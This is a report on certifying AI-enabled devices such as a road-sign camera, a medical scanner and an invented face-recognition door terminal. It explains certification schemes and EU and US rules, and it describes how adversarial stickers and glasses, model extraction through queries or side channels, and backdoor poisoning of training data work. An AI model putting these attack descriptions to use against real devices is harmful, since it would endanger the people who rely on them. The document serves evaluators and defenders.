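# Testing AI-enabled devices against adversarial examples, model extraction and data poisoning for security certification

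## What a security certification checks, and the three attacks on AI models

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines and attacks a product, and an authority then certifies that it meets a stated set of security requirements. Manufacturers have long had smart cards, payment terminals and tachographs certified this way. Many devices now contain a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. These devices include cameras that read road signs, door terminals that recognise faces and medical equipment that classifies scans. They face the attacks that threaten any computer, as well as attacks on the model itself. An attacker can alter the device's input (an adversarial example), copy the model (model extraction) or tamper with its training data (data poisoning).

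This report uses the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) with a companion evaluation method (ISO/IEC 18045). It gives laboratories a common set of requirements and a common way to check them, so buyers can compare results from different laboratories. Countries run their own schemes based on it. Where details depend on the scheme, this report uses the European Union's, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024).

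### One evaluation, from start to certificate

Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera unit that reads road signs for a car and wants it certified. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) distinguishes four roles. A sponsor commissions the evaluation and makes sure the laboratory receives the evidence. A developer builds the product. An evaluation laboratory, the accredited third party, examines and attacks it. A certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Separate organisations must fill these roles to prevent undue influence, except that the sponsor and developer may be the same. They often are, and the manufacturer then pays for the examination of its own product. The certification body's review is the main check on that arrangement. The EU scheme does not permit a manufacturer to assess itself.

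The manufacturer begins by writing a security target, a document stating what the product claims to protect, against whom and under what conditions. *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024), a course from the evaluation laboratory atsec, describes it as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator. The security target identifies the target of evaluation, which is the product or part of a product that the certificate will cover. It then lists the threats, the assumptions about the surroundings (for the camera, perhaps that only authorised garages open the housing), the security requirements, and how the product meets each of them. If there is a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for a class of products, the manufacturer can claim conformance to it instead of writing every requirement itself. If the security target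 covers the camera's update mechanism but leaves out its recognition model, the camera can receive a valid certificate without anyone having tested whether it can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

Before the full evaluation starts, the laboratory usually judges whether the product has a reasonable chance of passing. It then checks the security target, since every later activity relies on it. It next examines the design documents, the user guidance, the security of the development site and the functional tests. The vulnerability analysis uses all of these.

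The Common Criteria requirement for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, has five levels, which set how strong an attacker the product must resist. Laboratories express that strength as attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. The level also determines how much of the design the laboratory sees, according to *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

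| AVA_VAN level | Attack potential the product must resist | What the laboratory works from | EU assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | Security target, user guidance, the product itself, public information on vulnerabilities | Substantial |
| 2 | Basic | Level 1 material, plus functional specification, design and security architecture | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | Level 2 material, plus a selected part of the implementation and results of basic design tests | High |
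| 4 | Moderate | Level 3 material, with the implementation no longer limited to a selection | High |
| 5 | High | Level 4 material | High |

"Implementation" here includes source code and hardware drawings. A model's parameters and training records are not listed separately, so the laboratory and the camera's manufacturer need to settle early whether to count them. Buying the model from a supplier does not exempt the manufacturer, because the Common Criteria methodology requires evidence for every part of the target of evaluation, including parts that another developer produced. The laboratory and the certification body receive this material in confidence, so buyers do not see it.

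At every level, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses in similar products, identifies those that might apply, and tries to exploit them in a penetration test. For conventional components, it searches vulnerability databases. For a trained model, most of the relevant knowledge is in research papers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the literature at more than 11,000 references between 2021 and July 2024.

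The laboratory gives each requirement a verdict of pass or fail, which is inconclusive until the laboratory has decided. If any requirement fails, the overall verdict is a fail. The laboratory must then write an observation report, which identifies the problem, its severity and who has to resolve it. The developer may repair the product and submit new evidence during the evaluation. At the end, the laboratory justifies its verdicts in an evaluation technical report. This report can contain so much proprietary detail that the laboratory may have to sanitise it before giving a copy even to the sponsor.

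The certification body reviews the results, checks that the laboratory's report agrees with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly, and issues the certificate only if neither it nor the laboratory objects. It also writes a certification report based on the laboratory's report. Under the European Commission's rules, the certificate or the certification report must clearly state the scope of certification, including whether it covers the whole product or only parts of it. The label on the product shows the assurance level and the AVA_VAN level. A certificate is normally valid for at most five years. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the security target as well, so buyers can look up what the manufacturer claimed.

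The buyer may rely only on the assurance claim, which is that this version of the camera, in this configuration and under these assumptions, met its stated requirements, and that the laboratory found no way for an attacker of the stated strength to defeat them. The certification does not establish that the camera is free of weaknesses.

### How a trained model differs from ordinary software

According to Persson, the Common Criteria aim to provide assurance that a product's security functions are correct, that they are sufficient for the product's objectives, and that the product has no exploitable vulnerabilities. In ordinary software, an exploitable flaw usually has a specific location in the code. A programmer forgot to check the length of an input, or the designer overlooked a case, and an evaluator with the source code can point to the line.

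To make a trained model, by contrast, the developer writes a training program and gives it thousands of labelled images, and the program adjusts the model's parameters until its error on those images is small. No one writes down what makes a stop sign a stop sign. An evaluator who opens the finished camera finds generic arithmetic and a large file of numbers, and cannot tell from them how the camera will treat a sign with a sticker on it. Vassilev and colleagues define their field by attacks that exploit this "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning.

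Errors can therefore remain even when the implementation is correct. The camera may carry out every multiplication exactly as specified and still misread some signs, because training only makes errors rare on examples like those in the training set. A low error rate may be good enough in ordinary traffic. But an attacker looks for signs the camera misreads, so the average error rate on ordinary images is a poor predictor of what he will find.

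The laboratory also cannot rely on a proof, as it sometimes can with cryptography, where designers can prove that an algorithm is secure under given conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and researchers have begun to publish limits on what common defences can achieve. Some methods guarantee protection against small, mathematically bounded changes to an input, but they reduce accuracy or require more computation, and developers have had trouble scaling the formal ones to large networks. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack can show that they don't.

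Weaknesses in a model are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a missing length check can add it and rerun the tests, but a model seldom has an equivalent line to correct. The best-established remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such examples during training and includes them with their correct labels. This requires retraining the model, which is expensive, usually causes some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, and may change outputs unrelated to the weakness. Developers can instead put a detector in front of the model, but researchers bypassed ten such detectors in a single study, and later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as withstanding them.

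Replacing the model may not help, because attacks often transfer between models. An image that fools one model frequently fools another that a different team trained for the same task. Some alterations work on most images and across several network designs. By contrast, a flaw in one manufacturer's code normally affects only products that use that code.

The laboratory still has to do the conventional testing. A device with a model also has a network interface, an update mechanism and a memory chip, and an attacker will use the easiest way in.

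### The three attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a camera report a speed limit, while any driver still sees a stop sign. Researchers have done this with black and white stickers on real road signs, using patterns that kept working under varying physical conditions. The attack happens once the device is in use, requires no access to its internals, and compromises the integrity of the output. It is targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

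Attackers can make adversarial examples without mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages. Of the 4,600 cases it was uncertain about, 100 were adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A laboratory that tries only the sophisticated attacks from the literature could miss the simpler ones that criminals try first.

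Model extraction is the unauthorised recovery of a model's parameters, structure or behaviour. For example, a competitor buys one camera and makes a working copy of its recognition model without paying for the data or training. This breaches the model's confidentiality. (Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack under "privacy", which in this field covers secrets about the model as well as about people.) The competitor may feed the camera many images and either train a copy on its answers or calculate parameters algebraically from them. He may also measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it computes, a side channel that researchers have used to recover simple neural networks. Much of the literature assumes that the model runs on a cloud provider's server, where the provider can monitor and limit queries. The owner of a purchased camera has physical access to it, and no provider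 monitors its use.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose the camera's manufacturer buys labelled pictures of road signs, and someone at the supplier adds a small yellow square to a few hundred stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The model learns to associate the square with speed limits, so the finished camera reads normal stop signs correctly but misreads any that have a yellow square. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated a backdoor made with a small patch and switched labels in 2017.

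Poisoning compromises the integrity of training, though the damage shows up later. NIST's taxonomy therefore classifies poisoning attacks by their effect. Some degrade the model's overall performance, which the developer will usually notice from ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, while a backdoor changes it wherever the trigger appears. An accuracy test on clean images will generally miss both. A backdoor attacker must influence both the training data and what the device sees in use, so the saboteur at the supplier must still get a yellow square onto a real sign.

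The taxonomy includes other attacks, such as finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data or increasing a model's energy use. This report does not cover them.

### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of each attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of it, including its structure, parameters and training data, so he can compute directly which small change to an image moves the output furthest. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the camera reports a confidence score with each sign, he can vary the image and follow the score. If it reports only the name of the sign, he has to test images to find where the answer changes. Even so, he may not need many queries. Vassilev and colleagues report recent black-box methods that typically need fewer than 1,000.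 Attackers with partial knowledge, such as the structure but not the parameters, fall between these two cases.

Few real attackers start with full knowledge of the model, but laboratories and researchers use white-box attacks, which assume that knowledge, because they approximate the worst case and because secrecy is weak protection once a device is on sale. A black-box attacker who successfully extracts the model has nearly the same advantages as a white-box one. An attacker who doesn't extract it can still train a substitute model, design adversarial stickers against that, and rely on the attack also working on the device. The attack-potential score accounts for how much credit a product deserves for keeping its model secret.

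An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the product's defence. For example, the camera might blur each image slightly before recognition to remove the fine patterns on which many adversarial stickers depend. A standard attack tool would then fail, but an attacker who knows about the blurring can allow for it and print a coarser sticker that survives it. Research gives good reason to insist on adaptive attacks. In one study, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for each of 13 published defences and got past all of them. If the laboratory runs only off-the-shelf tools against the camera and they fail, it has learned little about whether an attacker who has studied the blurring would succeed. To build an adaptive attack, the laboratory needs to know how the defence works. The obvious place to find out is the design documents, which the manufacturer must hand over from AVA_VAN level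 2 upward.

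## What laws, standards and certification schemes require

Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer chooses what to claim, and a security target can leave out the device's AI model. Manufacturers have less choice under product law. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) obliges manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to address adversarial examples, model extraction and data poisoning, and the US medical-device regulator asks for evidence on the same three attacks. Neither sets a numerical threshold that a device must meet.

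### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and its fifth paragraph deals with attackers. High-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". For weaknesses specific to AI, these solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the following:

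- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of pre-trained components that the developer uses in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks, a group that includes model extraction
- model flaws, which the Act does not define.

An assessor examining a medical scanner can ask what the manufacturer has done about each item on this list. A manufacturer that has done nothing about poisoning has to explain why no measure was appropriate. But Article 15 does not require anyone to test the scanner by attacking it. The Act requires the manufacturer to keep signed and dated test reports in its technical documentation. A notified body, the independent organisation that checks certain products under EU law, must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the manufacturer's. For many high-risk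 uses outside product law, such as software that sorts job applications, the Act lets the manufacturer do the whole assessment itself.

Article 15 covers only some devices that contain a model. It covers the scanner if the scanner's AI function needs a notified body's assessment under medical-device law. A car's road-sign camera is not directly covered, because vehicle type approval belongs to a group of product laws (Section B of the Act's Annex I) to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 15 is not one of them (see the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A door terminal that only confirms that a badge belongs to the person holding it is also outside the Act's high-risk biometric category, which excludes this kind of one-to-one verification.

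The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its changes were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) lists the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

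The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 15 for products whose own sector law gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and requirements affected. The scanner's manufacturer may therefore not learn until a year before its deadline whether medical-device law will replace part of Article 15.

### How precise the obligation is

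*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the wording of Article 15 with machine-learning research and identifies several gaps that affect assessors.

The largest uncertainty is what "appropriate" means in Article 15. If an attacker can make the scanner miss a tumour in 5% of attempts, the assessor cannot tell from Article 15 whether that is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues conclude from other articles that the answer depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and that the remaining risk has to be acceptable, which still leaves the assessor to decide what risk is acceptable for this scanner.

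They also noticed that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attackers. They read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, since a manufacturer has more control over its own errors than over what attackers do. This argument rests mainly on a small difference in wording, and no court has examined it because the duty does not yet apply.

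A second gap concerns what to test, because the Act regulates AI systems while researchers mostly attack models. The scanner's system includes the software that prepares each image, the model that classifies it and the screen that shows the radiologist the result. Nolte and colleagues argue that the assessor must examine each component on its own and then combine the results, because Article 15 separately names training data, pre-trained components, the model and its inputs. Combining the results is difficult when the components depend on each other. The preparation software might remove an adversarial pattern that would have fooled the model alone, or distort an image in a way that an attacker can use.

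The Act also leaves "AI specific vulnerabilities" undefined. Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether a weakness would disappear if the model were replaced with rules written by a person. An unprotected maintenance port that lets an attacker alter the scanner's results would remain, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. A pattern that exploits what the model learned from its training images would stop working, so that weakness is specific to AI. This test helps divide work between machine-learning specialists and conventional security testers, although both are needed to assess an attack that enters through the port and then alters the model.

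The term "model flaws" is even vaguer. In software, a flaw is usually a programming error, but the other items on the Act's list are attacks that work against correctly programmed models. Nolte and colleagues would limit the term to flaws that make an AI-specific attack possible. They also point out that paragraph 5 requires only technical solutions, whereas other EU cybersecurity laws also require organisational measures, such as rules on who may change the data. This omission matters most for poisoning, which often starts with someone who has legitimate access to the training data.

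### The draft standard, prEN 18282

The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards. Manufacturers do not have to follow these standards, but those that do benefit from a presumption of conformity. This means the regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026).

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing the standard for Article 15(5) at the European Commission's request. Their draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, May 2026), has the manufacturer in turn describe the device's surroundings and the assets that need protection (clause 6), identify vulnerabilities and threats (clauses 7 and 8), decide which risks are relevant (clause 9), select measures (clause 10), test them (clause 11) and document the work (clause 12). The headings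 of the measures and tests correspond roughly as follows.

| Attack or weakness | Clause on measures | Closest clause on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1 | 11.4, poisoning resistance testing |
| Model poisoning | 10.2 | 11.4, poisoning resistance testing |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | 10.3 | 11.5, adversarial testing |
| Confidentiality attacks, including model extraction | 10.4 | 11.6, confidentiality testing |
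| Model flaws | 10.5 | 11.7, model or algorithm exploitation testing |

Each of these five clauses on measures has separate parts for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. To prevent poisoning, for example, a scanner manufacturer that buys labelled images from an outside supplier could accept only files that the supplier has digitally signed. To detect it, a second radiologist could relabel a sample of the images. If the labels disagree, the manufacturer could respond by setting the batch aside, and resolve the problem by retraining without it. "Control" in the draft means limiting the consequences over time, for instance by having a radiologist confirm every negative result until the new model is ready. The assessor would look for evidence of all five, so a manufacturer that relied entirely on checking its supplier would have to explain why the other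 measures were missing.

Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, is the most detailed of the testing clauses. Its parts cover identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and what the tester assumes the attacker knows. Clause 11.8 adds composite and red-team testing, in which testers typically combine several methods as a real attacker might. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria.

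The testing clause is about four pages long, and the acceptance criteria take up less than one of them. That leaves little room for numerical limits for different kinds of device, so the clause more likely sets out how manufacturers should choose and justify their own. The free public sample can't confirm this because it contains only the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions. The German standards body DIN lists the full text from 149.80 euros in its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

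The introduction and scope differ on how strict the criteria are. According to the scope, the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The introduction, however, allows a manufacturer to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible while methods are still developing, but two assessors could reasonably accept different justifications for the same weakness.

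The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". A mask worn in front of a door terminal is not a small perturbation, so a laboratory that tested only attacks fitting this definition would miss one of the most common attacks on face recognition. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that changes correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change to the input. Its definition of model extraction includes copying "sufficient parts" of a model, through direct access or repeated queries, but CEN-CENELEC do not explain in that definition how much is sufficient. The laboratory and manufacturer would need to agree on a measure, such as the copy's fidelity to the original.

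The draft resolves some of the points Nolte and colleagues raised. It includes organisational solutions in its scope, though the annex on organisational controls only recommends them. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, which covers more than programming errors. It has a clause on identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities, which they had asked the standards writers for, and a binding annex on the assets that need protection. The draft addresses the appropriate level of security with a process for accepting risk, but the scanner's assessor may still have to judge what success rate to tolerate.

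These clauses may still change. According to the catalogue entry, the draft is at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The German comment period ended on 15 July 2026. The entry shows no vote result and a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. It also lists the standard as not harmonised, so following it does not yet give a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that receives a positive enquiry vote can be published without a formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use it here, objections to the acceptance criteria may not affect the first edition.

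Another AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is further along. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It covers how a company manages its AI systems, so it can't replace a standard on attacks against them.

### When a certificate counts towards the AI Act

A manufacturer can also use a cybersecurity certificate to support a claim of compliance. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under a European scheme based on the EU Cybersecurity Act (Regulation (EU) 2019/881), provided that the reference has been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers, so a certificate that leaves out the scanner's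 model gives no presumption about adversarial examples.

The Cybersecurity Act's definition of a cyber threat includes accidental causes, while the AI Act places accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues warn that this mismatch could cause confusion about what a certificate proves. A laboratory can address this by stating in the security target which parts of Article 15(5) of the AI Act the evaluation covers.

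The obvious scheme for certifying an AI-enabled device is the EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme. It covers information and communication technology products, including hardware, software and their components, as well as protection profiles, so a device with a model can enter like any other product. Unlike Article 15, the EUCC defines a pass level, which requires the product to resist an attacker of the strength set by its AVA_VAN level. But it has no list of AI attacks that a laboratory must try. Its supporting documents explain how to evaluate smart cards and hardware in tamper-resistant enclosures, among other things, and the regulation's annexes list no equivalent for AI models. Two draft standards, ISO/IEC 26160 on evaluating AI functions and ISO/IEC 25959 on scoring attacks against deep learning, could eventually supply one.

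The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software with a data connection. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under its Article 12, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if two things are true. The product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of the second condition, a manufacturer that secures the network connection but not the model cannot claim compliance with both laws. According to the recitals, manufacturers should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessment.

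The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles, so Article 12 applies to neither the scanner nor the road-sign camera. The Act does cover biometric readers, including door terminals, and classes them as "important" products, which face stricter assessment. Many of these readers will not be high-risk under the AI Act and so will not need Article 12, but their manufacturers must still comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The technical detail for that law is also unfinished. In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that 17 draft standards were open for comment, covering products such as smart home assistants and connected toys.

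### ETSI's baseline and the FDA's guidance

ETSI has finished a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it applies to systems that use deep neural networks and sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. Under these principles, developers should, among other things, assess AI-specific threats, protect their data and models, check their supply chain, document where training data came from, test before release and monitor the system afterwards. To guard against extraction, they should also check that a model's outputs do not let users work out its non-public details or training data.

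These are useful questions for a laboratory to put to a manufacturer. If the scanner's developer cannot show where its training images came from, for example, the laboratory has a reason to look harder for poisoning. But the standard describes good practice and does not set a level of resistance, so a manufacturer can follow all 13 principles and still have a model that is easy to fool. When the trade association techUK published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI was still developing a companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216.

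Manufacturers of medical equipment sold in the United States submit their evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists threats that include data poisoning, model evasion, model stealing, model inversion (reconstructing information about the training data from the model) and data leakage. It also lists overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely), bias and declining performance, all of which an attacker might cause deliberately.

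The FDA asks the manufacturer to include these threats in its risk assessment and to explain its controls. It also asks for security testing suited to the model, such as penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Fuzz testing can find inputs that crash the scanner's software, but it is a poor way to find adversarial examples, because these are valid images that the software processes normally. A manufacturer that submits only conventional test results would therefore show little about whether the model can be evaded. The FDA's broader guidance on medical-device cybersecurity asks for penetration-test reports that describe the testers' independence and expertise and the scope, duration, methods and results of the testing.

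This gives the reviewer a good basis for judging how thorough the testing was. However, the draft does not specify a maximum attack success rate, and its recommendations are not binding. A final version may change them, so a manufacturer should confirm the guidance's current status before planning its submission.

The following table compares the six instruments. "Threshold" means a stated level of resistance that decides whether the device passes.

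| Instrument | Attacks named | Test required | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | No specific test; the documentation must include test reports | None; the level must be "appropriate" |
| prEN 18282 (draft, May 2026) | The same list, plus threats to generative models | Poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality, exploitation and red-team testing | A clause on acceptance criteria; the public sample does not include its text |
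| Cyber Resilience Act | Data poisoning and adversarial attacks, in the recitals only | Regular security tests, with no specific AI test | No AI-specific threshold; no known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale |
| EUCC | None specific to AI | Vulnerability analysis and penetration testing | Yes, the attack potential for the AVA_VAN level, but with no guidance specific to AI models |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Poisoning and other AI-specific threats, including recovery of model details | Security testing before release | None |
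| FDA draft guidance (January 2025) | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion and stealing, among others | Recommends security testing suited to the model, such as penetration and fuzz testing | None |

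## Setting the boundary of the evaluation and writing claims that can be tested

None of these laws sets a numerical limit for attacks on a trained model, so the manufacturer has to write one into its security target. The claim "The model is robust against adversarial attacks" is too vague to test. A laboratory that found one image the model misclassifies could call the claim false, and the manufacturer could reply that nobody would present such an image. To avoid that dispute, the laboratory and the manufacturer need to agree beforehand on what they are testing, what an attacker might want from it and which results would refute the claim.

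### An invented door terminal

The example in this section is a door terminal beside an office entrance. The product and all its figures are invented. It has a camera, a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor with its own memory) and a face-recognition network that runs on the device. The manufacturer trained the network on its own photographs and on images it bought from a supplier. The manufacturer sends updates over the air, and anyone can buy a terminal.

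When an employee enrols, the network turns a photograph of the employee's face into a list of numbers, called a template, which the terminal stores. When someone later stands at the door, software finds the face in the camera image, crops and resizes it, and the network computes a new list. The terminal compares this list with each stored template and calculates a similarity score between 0 and 1. If any score exceeds the decision threshold of 0.6, the door opens. After five failures in a row, the terminal locks for ten minutes. It logs every attempt, but the person outside sees only a green or red light.

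*Security of AI-Systems* (2022), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists features that raise or lower the risk to an AI system. By its criteria, the terminal's output lowers the risk because a light reveals less than a full set of scores would. Easy access raises the risk, since anyone can buy a terminal and show it as many faces as they like. The terminal also acts without a person checking its decisions, which the BSI rates as high risk. The purchased images are high risk too if the supplier cannot show where they came from.

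### Where to draw the boundary

The target of evaluation could be the network alone, the network with its camera and image preparation, or the whole terminal, and the choice changes what counts as a successful attack. The BSI and CEN-CENELEC likewise distinguish an AI system from the model inside it.

| Boundary | What the attacker can manipulate | Successful evasion | What lies outside |
|---|---|---|---|
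| Network only | The pixel values that reach the network | An altered image of a stranger scores above 0.6 | Camera, lockout, memory chip, updates |
| Network, camera and image preparation | Whatever is in front of the camera | The terminal reports a match for a stranger | Lockout, log, memory chip, updates |
| Whole terminal | All of the above, plus the housing, ports and radio link | The door opens for a stranger | The supplier's premises, the building's guards |

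Suppose an attacker computes a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes a stranger's picture match an employee's template in a face-recognition door lock. The attack works against the network alone but may fail at the door, because the attacker has to print the pattern and show it to a camera, and the camera's noise and the image resizing may destroy it. A printed photograph of an employee, however, opens the door for a stranger even though the network correctly recognises the face in the picture.

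The lockout also affects an attacker's chance of success. If a pair of printed glasses fools the recognition in 5% of attempts, an attacker with unlimited attempts needs about 20 on average, which might take a few minutes. With five attempts before the lockout, the chance of success on one visit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but the same glasses in the same light may well fail every time or work every time. Giulio Rossolini makes a similar point about safety in a talk listed in the TAIC Workshop's *Workshop Program*, arguing that it depends on how probable extreme failures are and how they affect the system, as well as on whether they exist.

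For model extraction, the boundary determines whether reading the memory chip is part of the evaluation. If the target is only the network, the chip is outside the boundary, and the laboratory would test only what an attacker can learn from queries. Poisoning is harder to fit within a boundary because the saboteur acts at the supplier, before the terminal exists, and none of the three boundaries includes the supplier. The laboratory can test the finished network for the effects of poisoning and examine how the manufacturer checked its data.

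The claims below cover the whole terminal, because a buyer wants the door to stay closed to strangers. But a weak network behind a strict lockout could pass, and a customer who later switched the lockout off would be exposed. The laboratory should therefore also test the network and the camera separately, as Nolte and colleagues recommend for AI systems generally. The narrowest boundary suits a company that sells the network to several terminal makers, because that company does not control their cameras or lockouts. A terminal maker could not use that company's certificate to show that its own terminal keeps the door closed to strangers.

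### What the attacker might want

The terminal has five assets that matter to attacks on its model:

- **Parameters**, the file of numbers in the terminal's memory. A competitor who copies them has the product, and an intruder who copies them can prepare white-box attacks. Someone who can alter them can add a backdoor.
- **Architecture**, the arrangement of the network's layers. If the manufacturer used a published design, there is little to keep secret. The BSI rates a public architecture that the developer retrained as a medium risk, and a custom one as low.
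- **Training data**, which the manufacturer and its supplier hold. The terminal does not contain them, but anyone who alters them can change how it behaves.
- **Decision threshold**, a single number. An attacker who lowers it from 0.6 to 0 can open the door with almost any face, without touching the network.
- **Update channel**, through which an attacker could replace the parameters and the threshold on every terminal at once.

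The manufacturer can check this list against the binding annex of AI-specific assets in prEN 18282. It should also state whether each asset needs protection for its secrecy, its integrity or both. An attacker gains little from reading the threshold but a great deal from changing it. The stored templates also need protection because they are personal data, but conventional security requirements can cover them.

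### One claim for each attack

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, reject goals such as "the system should be safe" as too general to test. Their example of a more specific goal, for biometric access control, is that unauthorised users must not get in through adversarial presentation or input manipulation. This gives the laboratory an outcome to look for, but it doesn't describe the attacker or quantify the result. Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for these separately, in a threat model and in a record of trials and success rates.

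The three claims below all apply to one firmware version with factory settings, a threshold of 0.6 and the lockout switched on, in indoor light between 200 and 1,000 lux. The attacker has enhanced-basic attack potential (AVA_VAN level 3), and the manufacturer has agreed to include the network's parameters in the material it gives the laboratory.

For adversarial examples, the weak wording is "the model is robust against adversarial attacks". A testable one is:

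> An unenrolled person who has bought another terminal to practise on cannot open the door by wearing printed glasses, patches or a paper mask. To test this, the laboratory designs these items with full knowledge of the network and its defences. The terminal rejects all ten testers when they wear none of the items. Each tester then makes 30 attempts wearing them, and the door opens in at most 3 of the 300 attempts.

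The perturbation set consists of the glasses, patches and masks. It excludes photographs of employees, which need a separate claim because the network identifies the face in them correctly. The terminal must normally reject the testers, so that ordinary mistakes are excluded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as penetration only if an attacker caused it by a feasible route, so a stranger who gets in because he happens to look like an employee does not refute the claim.

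Even an evaluation that ends in a pass or a fail needs a limit such as 3 in 300, because without one the laboratory and the manufacturer could disagree about whether a single opening is a failure. A buyer can also use the limit to judge the risk. At 1% per attempt, an intruder who makes five attempts on a visit has about a 5% chance of getting in, again assuming the attempts are independent. That may be acceptable for an office with a receptionist but not for a server room.

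For model extraction, the manufacturer might write that "the model is protected against theft". This does not define theft or say what the thief can do. A better claim is:

> The owner of one terminal cannot copy its network with fidelity above 70% on the agreed test set. The owner may enrol any faces, show the camera any number of images, download update files, open the housing, and connect to or take measurements from any component.

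The threshold means little without the right test set, since two face-recognition networks agree most of the time because both are usually right. Suppose each test case pairs an enrolled face with a face at the door. If the terminal decides 99% of pairs correctly and an unrelated public network decides 98% correctly, they disagree on at most 3%, so the public network has a fidelity of at least 97% without being a copy. The test set agreed for the evaluation therefore consists of 2,000 difficult pairs, half of which the terminal accepts, chosen so that the best public network agrees with the terminal on only about 60%. A fidelity well above 60% would suggest that the attacker had learned something from the terminal.

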